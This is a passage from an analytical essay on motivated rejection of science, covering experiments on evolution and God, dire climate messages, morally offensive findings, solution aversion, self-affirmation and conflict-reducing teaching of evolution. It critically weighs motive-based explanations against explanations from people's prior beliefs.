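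The students also read a misleading description of Darwin's theory, which called natural selection "generally an unstructured and random process". Mutations are random in the sense that they don't arise because an organism needs them, but natural selection isn't random, because it consistently favours traits that help organisms survive and reproduce. The students may have been less willing to accept a caricature. Conway Morris's version differs from Darwin's in its claims as well as in how it feels. A forced choice also measures which theory people prefer, so a student could switch while still thinking that Darwin was probably right.

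In the experiments described earlier from *Science and God* (Preston and Epley, 2009), people's automatic reactions to science and to God moved in opposite directions, depending on which seemed the better explanation. The experiments did not threaten participants' sense of meaning. The University of Illinois News Bureau reports that the effect did not appear to depend on a person's religious background.

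If that is right, even people with no faith to protect treat science and religion as rivals, which looks more like a habit of thought than a defence against an unwelcome finding. The historian of science Salman Hameed, quoted in Live Science's *God and Science*, objected that the researchers had framed the question around a supposed conflict. He said many people, including Isaac Newton, saw no conflict between their own scientific and religious beliefs. His historical point is fair, but people who would deny any conflict when asked might still react this way.

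### Dire messages about the climate

In the climate experiments that Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), the scientific message itself was the threat. Many people believe that the world is basically fair and that people mostly get what they deserve. This belief is hard to reconcile with a warming planet that ruins the lives of children who did nothing to cause it. Feinberg and Willer proposed that people protect their belief in a just world by doubting that the planet is warming.

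The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes an experiment with 97 Berkeley undergraduates. Researchers first measured how strongly the students believed in a just world, then had them read a news article about global warming. For half of them, the article ended with apocalyptic warnings, and for the other half, with possible solutions, such as new technology to cut emissions. Among strong believers in a just world, the dire ending increased scepticism about climate change and the hopeful one reduced it. Weak believers did not show this pattern.

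In the second experiment, the researchers tried to change the belief itself. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, 45 people unscrambled sentences. Half of them got sentences with a message like "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the rest got sentences with a message like "Often, justice will not prevail". Everyone then answered questions about how solid the evidence for climate change was. Feinberg and Willer report that both experiments supported their theory.

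This comes closer to motivated rejection than any death reminder does, but it can also be explained without motivation. Someone who is confident that the world is fair has reason to doubt that a disaster will fall mostly on blameless people. She may be reasoning from what she already believes, like the student who is sure of God and thinks evolution rules God out. The second experiment doesn't rule this out, because its sentences gave people a belief about justice rather than a wish. An article that ends in apocalypse also makes a bolder claim than one that ends with cleaner technology, so an honest reader might trust its author less and therefore doubt the rest of the article.

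The second experiment was also far too small. With about 22 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which is far larger than unscrambling a few sentences is likely to produce.

Willer and Feinberg came to share this worry about sample size. They and two colleagues proposed replications with 6,860 participants, almost 50 times as many as in the original experiments. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) describes the first studies as underpowered and notes that public opinion on the climate had shifted since. It is a plan without results, so it isn't evidence for or against the original finding.

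Later evidence concerns dire messages in general. Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports that nearly 250 researchers tested competing messages on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Dire messages made people more willing to share information about climate change, but they lowered support for climate policy among sceptics. This result, from a much larger sample, hints at the backlash that Feinberg and Willer described. But the sceptics may have turned against the policies without changing their minds about the climate.

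## Experiments on findings that offend or accuse the reader

Some findings are unwelcome because they offend or accuse the reader, not because they make life look pointless or the future hopeless. A man who reads that women make worse mentors than men may think this unfair to women, even though it doesn't accuse him of anything. A man who eats beef may feel accused when he reads that cattle suffer much as dogs do. Experimenters have studied both reactions but haven't always distinguished between them.

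### The same study with a different conclusion

The largest set of experiments on offence used the matched-materials design. Clark, Kerry and colleagues (2025), in *Morally offensive scientific findings activate cognitive chicanery*, ran five experiments with 7,040 American adults in total, and registered their plans for four of them in advance. Participants read short research summaries, some of which came in two versions. One summary described a survey of 1,278 people in which liberals and conservatives both accepted scientific findings that suited their politics, but one side was much less willing to accept findings that didn't. The less open-minded side was liberals in one version and conservatives in the other. In another pair of summaries, either men or women were better mentors.

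Participants then judged how clear the writing was, whether research could answer the question at all, whether the results were offensive, harmful or unfair, and whether a conference should reject the summary. Clark and colleagues reason that swapping the words "liberals" and "conservatives" doesn't make a paragraph harder to read. If people find it less clear when their own side comes off badly, they probably want a reason to dismiss it.

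The first experiment, with 397 people, gave this idea little support. Across three summaries, the correlations between taking offence and finding the text confusing were 0.09, 0.10 and −0.11. The negative correlation was for a deliberately hard-to-follow summary about diversity programmes, which people who took more offence found slightly clearer. This is not very surprising because, as Clark and colleagues point out, it is hard to take offence at something you can't understand. They give this as a reason to think that when offence and confusion do go together, the offence came first.

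The comparison between versions was also mixed. Women took more offence when the summary said that men were better mentors, but they didn't find it any less clear. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants both reported more confusion when the summary said the other side was more open-minded, by 0.42 and 0.61 points respectively on a seven-point scale. But the right-leaning participants weren't significantly more offended by that version, so offence may not have caused their confusion.

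In the second experiment, with 599 people, Clark and colleagues made it less obvious whether the summaries were clear, to leave more room for disagreement. The version people read had little or no effect on how clear they found the text, and the researchers concluded that this experiment provided "virtually no evidence that offense is causing confusion". The version did have a small effect on whether people thought research could answer the question.

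The third experiment, with 802 people, used a summary saying that either liberals or conservatives were more intolerant. Conservatives rated the summary 0.52 points less clear when it called conservatives more intolerant. The corresponding difference for liberals, 0.20 points, was not significant. Both groups were more inclined to say that data couldn't settle the question when the result went against them. Everyone had to pass a comprehension check before giving these ratings, so participants who called the summary unclear had at least understood the result.

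In the fourth experiment, 3,222 people read one summary each and saw comments that earlier participants had supposedly written, such as "This writing is unclear and incomprehensible." They rated how strongly they endorsed or opposed each comment. Among those who read the summary about intolerance, the effect on the comments about clarity was now 0.55 points for liberals and 1.53 for conservatives. In the fifth experiment, people instead said whether they *agreed* with the same two comments about the same finding, and the effect was about half as large.

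This difference may be due to chance or to the samples, but it may also mean that people were using the comments to express disapproval. Endorsing a hostile comment is a bit like voting against the study, and half of the participants in the fourth experiment had reason to think that other people would see their endorsements. Clark and colleagues had hoped this would make people more eager to suppress the finding, but it didn't. So they never managed to vary the wish to suppress a finding while keeping the finding the same.

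The correlations between wanting to suppress the research and finding it confusing were higher, at up to 0.67 in the first two experiments, but the measures overlapped. Two of the three questions about suppression asked whether the summary was too unclear or too difficult for a conference, and anyone who found it confusing would naturally say yes to those.

### Stupid researchers and cunning ones

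The fifth experiment, with 2,020 people, tested many more ways of dismissing a study. Clark and colleagues took some from the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer's list of tricks for winning arguments, and others from a declassified American manual for wartime saboteurs, which recommends sending every decision to a large committee. They also wrote pairs of complaints that seem to contradict each other, such as that the researchers were clearly unintelligent and that they were using their high intelligence to manipulate people.

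The table shows how responses changed when the summary called the reader's own side the more intolerant one. The numbers are points on seven-point scales.

| Response | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| The finding is offensive or morally wrong | +0.38 | +1.17 |
| The finding should not spread | +0.52 | +1.52 |
| The writing is unclear | +0.31 | +0.67 |
| Research can't settle this | +0.45 | +1.09 |
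| The sample should be much larger | +0.46 | +0.99 |
| Talking to a few people is better than using numbers | +0.32 | +0.44 |
| The researchers are unintelligent | +0.34 | +0.74 |
| The researchers are clever manipulators | +0.55 | +1.14 |
| This is old news | +0.33 | +0.30 |
| This is preposterous | +0.68 | +1.78 |
| The finding is probably true | −0.52 | −1.89 |

Every response moved in the expected direction on both sides. But this doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves, because each participant rated only one comment from each contradictory pair about a given finding. Some readers may have consistently thought the researchers stupid while others consistently thought them cunning.

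People also agreed less with praise for the study when its findings went against their side. Clark and colleagues think readers use many strategies at once, in a kind of "overkill". A simpler explanation seems to be that readers formed a low opinion of the study and then agreed with whatever criticism the experimenters offered. That would be one strategy rather than a dozen, though it would still be motivated rejection if the low opinion came from disliking the conclusion.

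### Could the readers simply have had different priors?

Clark and colleagues didn't meet the first item on the checklist for a convincing study, because they didn't measure how likely people thought each conclusion was beforehand. They acknowledge that differing priors could explain many results of this kind, and say they asked about the writing and the research question to reduce the problem. This works better for some responses than for others.

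People's prior beliefs easily explain why they thought an unwelcome finding was preposterous or unlikely to be true. A conservative who has seen a lot of intolerance from liberals and little from conservatives should be surprised to read that conservatives are more intolerant. He can also reasonably think less of the researchers, much as Joan thought less of the laboratory after it reported that candles cause asthma.

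The complaint about sample size can be reasonable too. Suppose every 100 people in a survey triple the odds that its conclusion is true. A reader who starts at even odds needs a survey of 200 people to reach odds of 9 to 1. A reader who starts at odds of 1 to 27 needs 500 to reach the same odds. They can disagree about whether 300 people are enough without either being biased.

Saying that research can't answer the question is less reasonable, but it can be partly defended. If a bathroom scale shows that an adult weighs 20 kilograms, he concludes that the scale is broken, and a reader who is sure that conservatives are tolerant may likewise conclude that surveys are a poor way of measuring tolerance. But some participants agreed that the question made no sense to ask, and whether a question makes sense should not depend on its answer.

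Complaints about clarity are the hardest to explain by readers' prior beliefs, since the prose was the same. A sentence that contradicts what readers expect may take a second reading, but this probably has little effect in a short paragraph. However, the clarity results were also among the least consistent. The second experiment found almost no effect on clarity, and in the fifth the effect was negligible for the summary about mentors.

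Both sides were more inclined to agree that the finding was "old news" when they saw the version they disliked. Prior beliefs seem to predict the opposite, because someone who finds a result surprising should be less inclined to say that everybody already knew it. But the full comment was "This is old news—nobody needs to pay attention to this", and a person who thought the study worthless might have agreed because of the second half.

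In the fourth experiment, Clark and colleagues used three comments to measure whether people preferred anecdotes to data. Conservatives moved 2.16 points on these comments, further than on any other measure. But one of the three was "I know these claims are false", and another said that the reader's own experience contradicted the findings. Anyone who already believed the findings were wrong would endorse both, even without preferring anecdotes to data.

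These experiments show that Americans judge the same study more harshly when it goes against their political side, but reveal much less about why. Celniker and Ditto's studies measured preferences and priors separately, so they are better evidence that preferences play a part.

The fourth experiment also measured trust in science in general. After reading that their own side was intolerant, liberals trusted science 0.17 points less and conservatives 0.50 points less. Zarzeczna and Proulx expect people to dismiss a particular claim without turning against science as a whole, but this result suggests that dislike of a finding can slightly reduce trust in science generally. Similarly, Bayes (2022) argues in *Moral Convictions and Threats to Science* that people may judge unfavourable evidence especially harshly when they hold a position as a matter of right and wrong, and that this can damage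 the credibility of scientists and of science as a process. However, Clark and colleagues measured trust immediately after people read the summary, so the effect may not last.

### Offence without accusation

The political summaries both offended and accused people, because they described the reader's own side as closed-minded or intolerant. The summary about mentors is more useful for studying offence alone. Men took more offence when it reported that men were better mentors than when it reported that women were, even though the first finding flattered men. In the first experiment, this extra offence had virtually no effect on men's other judgements of the research.

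In the second experiment, participants as a whole were more likely to say that research couldn't answer the question when they read that men came out ahead. Which version they read explained about 1% of the variation in their answers. In the fifth experiment, the offensive version said that people benefit more from male mentors, and the control version said that they benefit more from mentors of their own sex. People who read the offensive version were somewhat more likely to call the finding preposterous and less likely to believe it. The effects on clarity, sample size, anecdotes and "old news" were below the usual threshold for a small effect.

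In these studies, accusing people's own side therefore seems to affect their judgement more than offending them does. The evidence for this is weak, because the summaries also differed in other ways. Most Americans probably have firmer opinions about which party is intolerant than about which sex makes better mentors, so their prior opinions would also affect their judgement more in the political case.

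Other researchers have found stronger effects of offence. Steve Stewart-Williams and colleagues gave people a made-up popular-science article about a sex difference, for example that men draw better than women, or the reverse. Both sexes found the article less credible when the difference favoured men. According to Clark and colleagues' summary of this research, people were more critical of findings that favoured men partly because they thought them harmful to women.

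The findings in those experiments were favorable to men, so a theory that people only defend themselves or their own group can't easily explain the men's reaction. Kunda's theory can, since men may want a finding to be false for the sake of women. The men may also have honestly distrusted the findings. Scientists have often made claims about female inferiority that turned out to be wrong, and a reader who knows this has some reason to discount another one.

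In 2016 Bender, Rothmund and colleagues tested whether research has to threaten a moral value to affect how people respond to it, or whether reminding them of the value is enough. Across three studies, people's values shaped how they judged and talked about research when it threatened a value that was central to how they saw themselves. In the third study, the experimenters made the value prominent for everyone and varied the threat, which still increased the influence of people's values. This helps to rule out the explanation that people were simply thinking about morality, but prior beliefs could still explain the result, because people who care a lot about a value often hold factual beliefs that go with it.

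### Eating meat and hiring women

Studies of accusation test how readers respond to a factual claim that, if true, would make them wrongdoers. Meat eaters are convenient subjects because most dislike hurting animals and many would find it harder to eat an animal they thought had a rich mental life.

Brock Bastian and colleagues reported three studies of this in 2012. In the first, people credited animals they considered suitable to eat with fewer mental capacities. The causation could easily run the other way, since people may choose to eat animals they think have simpler minds. In the second, meat eaters judged the minds of a cow and a sheep, one described as living on a farm and the other as bound for slaughter. They credited the one bound for slaughter with less of a mind. In the third, people credited animals with less of a mind if they expected to eat meat a few minutes later, and this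 denial seemed to make them feel better about eating it.

The last two studies avoid many of the problems with the political ones. What will happen to a sheep next month and what a participant is about to eat are not evidence about whether the sheep can feel fear now. The experimenters also changed these things themselves, so different priors about sheep can't explain the results. But the samples were small, and participants gave opinions about animals without judging any scientific evidence. Someone who plays down a sheep's feelings before a meal might still accept a good study of them.

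In three experiments published in 2015, Ian Handley and colleagues asked men and women to read the abstract of a real study that had found bias against women in science, and to rate its quality. Men rated it lower than women did. In the experiment with university faculty, the gap was larger in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than in other subjects. The research had found bias in these fields, so the men in them had more to lose by accepting it.

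In another of the experiments, some participants read an altered abstract that reported no bias, and the difference between men's and women's ratings depended on which version they had read. This shows that men weren't just harsher critics of research in general. But we would also expect this result if men and women started with different beliefs. A woman who has spent twenty years in a physics department may have seen bias that her male colleagues didn't notice, which would give her honest grounds for finding the study more convincing. Men who have sat on many hiring committees and seen nothing wrong would likewise have honest grounds for finding it less convincing.

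A gap between two groups also can't show which one is biased. Men may have rated the research too low, women may have rated it too high, or both. Ratings from people who hadn't yet seen the result, like those Celniker and Ditto collected, would have helped settle this.

### An excuse for keeping twenty dollars

The most careful test of accusation found no effect. *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (Stoetzer and Zimmermann, 2024) tested whether people deny human responsibility for climate change in order to excuse their own behaviour. Someone who flies a lot or drives a large car has a reason to hope that scientists are wrong about carbon dioxide. But people who drive large cars differ from other people in many ways, so the researchers gave randomly chosen participants a new reason to hope this.

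The experiment was a registered report with 4,000 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, sex, income, region and education. The researchers divided them into five groups of about 800. In one group, each person learned that $20 would go to an organisation that fights climate change unless they took it for themselves. In the control group, people divided $20 between two such organisations and could not keep any of it.

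Everyone in both groups then had to guess, without warning, how many climate scientists in every 100 doubt that recent warming is mainly due to humans. The researchers offered up to $4 for a guess close to the result of a real survey of scientists. If people distort their beliefs to excuse themselves, those who could have taken the money should have guessed higher, since it is easier to take money from a climate charity if the experts are unsure that humans are to blame.

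About 41% of the people who could take the money took it. But the group that could take it guessed on average that 33.3 scientists in 100 had doubts, compared with 35.6 in the control group. The difference of −2.2 was opposite to the predicted direction and not significant (95% confidence interval −5.3 to 0.8).

The result is fairly precise, since the top of the interval means that the opportunity to take the money probably didn't raise the average guess by more than about one scientist in 100. Only the people who took the money needed an excuse, so the effect on them could be larger than the average. If nobody else's guess changed, the limit for the takers would be 0.84/0.41, or about two scientists in 100.

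Two further groups made the same choices about money and then chose between two short videos. One video followed the science on climate change, and the other played down the role of humans. About 50% of those who could have taken the $20 chose the slanted video, compared with 51% of the controls. The last group learned about the videos before deciding about the money, so they knew that an excuse was available. About 44% of them took the money, compared with 41% of those who didn't know, and this difference was not significant either. People on lower incomes, for whom $20 should be more tempting, did not distort their beliefs more than others.

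People who took the money were significantly more likely to choose the slanted video, but the opportunity to take the money didn't make people choose it more often overall. Wanting an excuse is therefore a less likely explanation than caring less about the climate, which would make people both more willing to take the money and more curious about a sceptical video. A survey that measured only the correlation would have looked like evidence that people want excuses.

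### Was the accusation too weak?

One objection is that taking $20 from a charity is too little to feel guilty about, and the average stake was even smaller. A computer chose one participant in ten for an extra payment. In the groups that guessed about scientists, it then picked at random whether the money decision or the guess would count. The decision about the $20 therefore had a one in twenty chance of counting in those groups, which made it worth $1 on average.

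Small sums have been enough to distort beliefs in other experiments, though. Stoetzer and Zimmermann borrowed their method from research in which people behave selfishly for small rewards and adjust their beliefs to justify it, for instance by deciding that the other player is selfish too. It isn't obvious why a few dollars would distort people's beliefs about a stranger but not their beliefs about scientists.

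A better objection may be that the participants didn't need this particular excuse. Someone who takes the money can tell himself he needs it, or that $20 won't change the climate, without forming any view about what scientists think. By 1990 dissonance researchers had concluded that people are less likely to change their attitudes if they have another way to feel good about themselves. The experiment also didn't measure guilt, so we can't tell whether the people who took the money felt accused. Stoetzer and Zimmermann suggest they may not have, because many people consider it acceptable to harm the climate.

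Stoetzer and Zimmermann also treat the control group's answers as beliefs without motivated reasoning, but its members drive, fly and eat meat like everyone else. If that already gives them a reason to doubt climate science, the experiment tested only whether a small extra reason changes their beliefs. It may have no effect on people who have spent years making excuses for their driving.

Most participants left the donation alone, and they may also have lowered their guesses because they wanted to believe that it went to a good cause. If they lowered them by 5, the people who took the money could have raised theirs by nearly 2 and the overall difference would still have been −2.2. Stoetzer and Zimmermann found some sign of this in an unplanned analysis. The opportunity to take the money lowered the median guess by 5 and the 25th-percentile guess by 2, though both results were only just significant.

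The other possibility they raise is that group identity matters more than self-interest. In the control group, Republicans' estimate of how many scientists in 100 had doubts was 13 higher than Democrats', and 60% of Republicans chose the slanted video, compared with 39% of Democrats. These differences are much larger than any the $20 produced. They fit Kahan's theory but are only weak evidence for it, because the experiment didn't randomly assign group identity, and Republicans and Democrats also trust people who tell them different things about climate science. The differences do show that the questions were sensitive enough to detect effects of that size, which makes it harder to blame the null result on bad measurement.

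When the researchers looked at the parties separately, Democrats who could take the money guessed 4.5 scientists *higher* than Democrats who couldn't, while Republicans who could take it guessed 3.3 lower than Republicans who couldn't. Perhaps Democrats felt more accused because they care more about the climate. But neither difference was significant at the usual level, and with this many comparisons, differences like these often appear by chance.

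Even the control group thought that more than a third of climate scientists had doubts, though scientists are nearly unanimous. Most of this error was evidently there before anyone could take $20. People may simply not know what scientists think, in which case information would help them.

### When people dislike the remedy

People may accept a finding but dislike what others want to do about it. A carbon tax conflicts with the principles of free-market supporters, even though the finding that the planet is warming doesn't insult or accuse them. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) propose that some people doubt a problem exists because they dislike the proposed remedy. "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem," Troy Campbell said in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014).

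Four studies, using both surveys and experiments, tested whether people play down a problem when they dislike the proposed remedy. In one experiment, people read a scientific forecast of how much the planet would warm, together with a policy for dealing with it. When the policy was government regulation, 22% of Republicans expected at least as much warming as the forecast. When the policy relied on the free market, 55% did. The policy made no such difference to Democrats. In the fourth study, the problem was crime and the remedy was looser gun laws, and supporters of gun control were the ones who played down the problem.

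This design has an important advantage over Clark and colleagues' experiments because everyone reads the same finding and only the remedy changes. People's prior beliefs about the finding should therefore be the same in both groups. If Republicans doubted the forecast only because they thought warming was unlikely, they should have doubted it just as much when the remedy was the free market.

A proposed solution can be evidence about the person describing the problem, so Campbell is nearly but not quite right that, logically, it shouldn't affect whether someone believes in the problem. A scientist who forecasts warming and also recommends regulation may look like a campaigner to a conservative. If the scientist recommends a market solution instead, the conservative has less reason to suspect that the forecast is meant to promote left-wing policies, and would trust it more, as Joan might trust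 a different laboratory. A supporter of gun control can make the same inference about somebody who says that burglaries are common and that everyone should therefore own a gun.

*Not My Pandemic* (2021) repeated the experiment with Covid as the subject. In September 2020, researchers recruited equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats and kept the 438 people who finished the survey and passed its attention checks. Participants watched a one-minute video that emphasised either market competition or strict government policies for controlling the virus. Both videos ended with the same expert projection that 280,000 Americans would have died of Covid by the end of the year if people followed public health guidelines, and 480,000 if they didn't. Participants then gave their own estimates for both cases.

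Conservatives gave higher estimates after the market video than after the government one, as solution aversion predicts, and so did strong supporters of free markets. But the video's effect depended on political ideology only when people imagined that everyone followed the guidelines, and on support for free markets only when they imagined that people didn't. The researchers had expected both results in both cases, so half of these predictions failed. They call the study a successful replication, but it is only a partial one.

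The liberals in this study didn't change their estimates of deaths. After watching the market video, they were less likely to support emergency authorisation of Covid vaccines, which the researchers count as solution aversion on the left. But support for authorisation is an opinion about policy, and a person can oppose rushing a vaccine while fully accepting how dangerous the virus is. Campbell and Kay's study of gun control is therefore better evidence that liberals also doubt a problem when they dislike its remedy.

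Neither paper rules out distrust of the source as an explanation, because participants got the finding and the remedy together. A study could test this by attributing the forecast to scientists who oppose regulation, and the call for regulation to a politician uninvolved in the research. Conservatives who were judging the scientists by their politics should then accept the forecast, while those who doubted it because they dreaded regulation should still resist it.

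## Experiments that try to remove the threat

If people doubt a finding because its implications are hard to bear, they should doubt it less once those implications become easier to bear, even if the evidence stays the same. Campbell and Kay's experiments worked a little like this, since a free-market remedy made a forecast of warming less unwelcome to Republicans. The Sagan passage did too, by making a purely material world seem less bleak. Other researchers have tried to make readers feel more secure, or to show that a finding doesn't imply what they fear.

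Among the three parents who read about scented candles, an experiment that removes the threat has to raise Ruth's confidence but not Tom's or Joan's. If something made the result bearable for Ruth, she would count the study as 8 to 1 evidence instead of 2 to 1, and her confidence would rise from 33% to 67%. Tom is held back by his low prior and Joan by her doubts about the laboratory. Neither has any dread to relieve, so both should stay at 33%.

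Suppose someone tells all three parents that the head of the laboratory burns candles at home and had hoped to find them harmless. Ruth may feel less accused, because a respectable scientist burns them too. But Joan, who never had a motive to reject the finding, loses her reason for thinking that the laboratory would have reported harm whatever the truth. If she now counts the study as 8 to 1 evidence, she too moves from 33% to 67%.

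### Writing about something else that matters

In *self-affirmation*, people reflect on a value they hold, to make a threat easier to bear. Typically they pick the value that matters most to them from a list and write about why it matters. People in the comparison group write about why a value that matters little to them might matter to someone else. The idea comes from the psychologist Claude Steele, who argued in the 1980s that people want to see themselves as good and capable overall. On this view, someone who has just thought about being a loyal friend can more easily accept that she was wrong about something else.

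In *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Steele (2000) tested whether self-affirmation changes how people respond to evidence. In two studies, people considered evidence against their own view of capital punishment, and those who had affirmed themselves found it more persuasive. In the third study, on abortion, affirmed participants were more critical than the others of an advocate who shared their view, and less confident in that view. A good mood alone wouldn't obviously explain this result, because it might make people agree with whatever came next rather than criticize an ally.

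Self-affirmation detects a motive better than reassurance about the finding does, because an essay about friendship contains no information about whether executions deter murder or whether the researchers are honest. It could also overcome part of the limit set by Little's equivalence result. If Ruth had dreaded this news for years, her estimate would start at one chance in 17 (about 6%), and no series of studies would distinguish her from Tom. But if writing about friendship removed her dread, her estimate should rise to 20% before she read anything, while Tom's should not change.

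In *Do Messages about Health Risks Threaten the Self?* (2000), David Sherman, Leif Nelson and Steele tried the exercise with a report on the risks of caffeine. Coffee drinkers who didn't do the exercise were more critical of the report than other people were, much as in Kunda's experiment, but those who did it were not. Writing an essay doesn't change how healthy a coffee drinker has been, so honest doubts based on her own good health can't explain why the gap closed.

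The effect on most people is probably small. In *The Impact of Self-Affirmation on Health-Behavior Change*, Tracy Epton and colleagues (2015) combined experiments on health messages and found that the exercise raised acceptance of the message by an average of 0.17 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.31). At that size, about 57% of the people who did the exercise would be more accepting than the average person who didn't.

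Self-affirmation may hardly work at all in politics. *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (Lyons et al., 2022) brought together studies by separate research teams, which used different versions of the exercise and measured different things, including factual beliefs, conspiracy beliefs and policy opinions. The teams consistently found little effect.

Kahan's theory offers one explanation for the null results. Writing about friendship may help a man feel better about himself, but his friends will still disapprove if he changes his mind about the climate. The results fit less well with the meaning maintenance model's idea that one framework can stand in for another. Zarzeczna and Proulx use "affirmation" differently, to mean turning to another framework, such as religion, when science disappoints. This suggests a risk in the exercise, since a student who chooses religion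 as her most important value before reading about evolution may strengthen the belief she thinks evolution threatens.

A null result could also mean that the exercise didn't relieve the threat, or that people felt none. *Threatened by science* (2026), an article in *Public Understanding of Science*, addresses this ambiguity by examining the role of threat in motivated rejection and whether affirmations in science communication can reduce it. Measuring both threat and rejection is useful because one can change without the other. If affirmed readers felt less threatened but rejected the finding just as often, threat would look like a poor explanation for their rejection.

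### Telling students that evolution leaves room for God

Biology instructors have tried the more direct approach of telling students that they can accept evolution without giving up God. An early version, a two-week module at Arizona State University, covered a range of views on religion and evolution and introduced some religious scientists. In surveys of 60 students before and after the module, the number who saw a conflict between religion and evolution fell by half (Scientific American, 2017). The researchers then cut the module to six minutes, and early results suggested that the shorter version also reduced perceived conflict.

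Non-religious students also saw less conflict between religion and evolution after the module, according to ASU News (2017). They had no faith to protect, so the module most likely corrected a mistaken belief about what evolution implies. It may have done the same for the religious students. Students could also see less conflict without accepting evolution, and after two weeks of hearing that religion and evolution are compatible, they knew which answer their instructor would prefer.

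Aini, Supriya and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict reducing practices in evolution education*, measured acceptance of evolution itself, surveying 6,719 students in 55 introductory biology courses before and after they learned about evolution. Afterwards, students rated how much their instructor had shown them religious scientists, leaders and church members who accept evolution. They also rated how much the instructor had let them make up their own minds, which the researchers call *autonomy*.

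Highly religious Christians, about a sixth of the sample, accepted human evolution slightly more after the course if they had noticed more religious examples. Their acceptance was 0.04 points higher for each logit, the unit of a scale that the researchers derived from the students' ratings. The examples made no significant difference to any other group. Autonomy was more strongly related to acceptance, at 0.08 points per logit, and this relationship did not depend significantly on students' religion or how religious they were.

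If religious students doubt evolution because it threatens their faith, it makes sense that religious examples would help only them. The autonomy result needs another explanation, because atheists have no faith to protect. Perhaps both religious and nonreligious students dislike pressure and listen better without it.

But nobody assigned the students to these experiences, and they gave their ratings at the end of the course, when some had already changed their minds. A Christian who has come to accept evolution may be more likely to remember the religious scientists, while one who still rejects it may feel that the instructor was pushing him. Aini and colleagues adjusted for how much students accepted and understood evolution beforehand, but this doesn't account for changes of mind during the course. They also checked the ratings against recordings and course materials from six instructors,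 and their own judgement matched that of most students in the class 92% of the time. This suggests that classes as a whole reported their teaching accurately, but it is much weaker evidence about why two students in the same class reported it differently.

*Evidence for the Efficacy of Conflict-Reducing Practices in Undergraduate Evolution Education* (Aini, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that avoids these problems. More than 2,000 biology students watched different versions of a video lesson on evolution. One version made no attempt to reduce conflict between religion and evolution. In the others, either a Christian or a non-religious instructor used conflict-reducing practices. These versions lowered perceived conflict and raised acceptance of human evolution, and the two instructors were about equally effective.

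This is good evidence that the practices caused the gain. The comparison between instructors also makes it less likely that the gain came from students accepting evolution because a fellow believer vouched for it. If that were the full explanation, the Christian instructor should have done clearly better. Trust could still have played a part. If a student assumed that biologists look down on her faith, hearing a non-religious biologist speak of it with respect would show her otherwise, and she might then give more weight to what biologists say about fossils.

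### How acceptance can rise without a motive

Even if trust stayed the same, reassurance could raise acceptance among people who had no wish in the matter. Take the student who is 90% sure that God exists and thinks evolution can be true only if God does not. Suppose she would be 95% sure of evolution if there were no God. The probability she gives it is:

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095

Her instructor then convinces her that God could have used evolution. She decides that if God exists, evolution has a 70% chance of being true:

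0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.725

Her estimate rises from about 10% to 73%, although she has seen no new evidence about where species came from and her hopes played no part. A classmate who gives God a 5% chance but otherwise reasons the same way goes only from 90% to 94%. Reassurance would therefore help religious students most even if everyone reasoned honestly, so a larger gain among believers can't show that they had been defending their faith.

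The reassurance may also change what students think the claim means. One survey item used to measure acceptance describes the human species as "a result of evolution from an ancestral group". A student who thinks that God guided the process can agree with this. If she once assumed that "evolution" meant a process without God, and now uses the word for guided evolution too, her score may go up even though her opinion of unguided evolution hasn't changed.

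Testing students who *hope* there is no God would help separate these explanations. Suppose one of them thinks God is as likely to exist as not, and otherwise has the same beliefs as the student above. Learning that God and evolution are compatible should raise his estimate of evolution from 48% to 83%. But if he was inclined to believe in evolution partly because it seemed to rule out God, the lesson would also make evolution less appealing to him. An equally unsure student who hopes God exists would find evolution more appealing after the lesson. If both students' estimates changed by the same amount, the lesson probably worked by correcting a belief. A much larger change in the student who hopes God exists would suggest that the students' wishes mattered.

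### Giving people a reason to accept the finding

Another way to separate information from motive is to change what people want. In *When and How Different Motives Can Drive Motivated Political Reasoning*, Robin Bayes, James Druckman, Avery Goods and Daniel Molden (2020) tried this with Republicans' opinions on climate change. They encouraged people to form accurate beliefs, uphold their moral values or side with their group, and used messages suited to these aims. They reported that messages that fitted the motive could shift opinion.

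This approach leaves the threat in place but gives people something to gain from accepting the finding. A Republican who wants to be loyal to his party can believe in climate change without discomfort if he thinks many other Republicans do. If the results hold up, they are also evidence against the view that all resistance to climate science is party loyalty, since an appeal to the group wouldn't address someone's worries about accuracy or morals.

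The messages also contain information. Someone who trusts other Republicans and hears that many of them accept climate change can reasonably become a little more confident that it is real. The most useful comparison is between people who read the same message with different motives, because a difference between them can't come from the message alone. Even then, asking people to think about their group may simply draw their attention to the sentence about Republicans, regardless of what they want to be true about the climate.

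### When the unwelcome implication is real

Reassurance can mislead people, because some findings do have the implications they fear. If cattle suffer much as dogs do, a man who eats beef has a reason to worry about eating it. If a campaigner gets him to accept the science by telling him it has no bearing on what he eats, he will be right about cattle but wrong about what the finding means for his diet.

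Evolution raises the same difficulty. Common descent contradicts the beliefs of a student who reads Genesis as literal history, and an instructor who tells her that the two don't conflict is wrong. Believers who read Genesis less literally may also lose something, because evolution weakens an old argument for God, that only a designer could have made something as intricate as an eye. A person whose faith rested mainly on that argument has less reason to believe, even though God and evolution are compatible.

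A lecture that features only religious biologists also gives a misleading picture of the profession, since most American biologists don't believe in God.

The best reply is that instructors can reassure students without saying anything false. They can report that many religious people accept evolution, that other people think it counts against God's existence, and that students will have to make up their own minds. The module at Arizona State presented a range of views, but Elizabeth Barnes, one of the researchers, told ASU News that questions about purpose, ethics and the existence of God "are explored through religion", which is a disputed philosophical position. A student who accepts evolution only because she thinks those questions belong to religion rather than science may reject evolution again if a philosophy course changes her mind about that.

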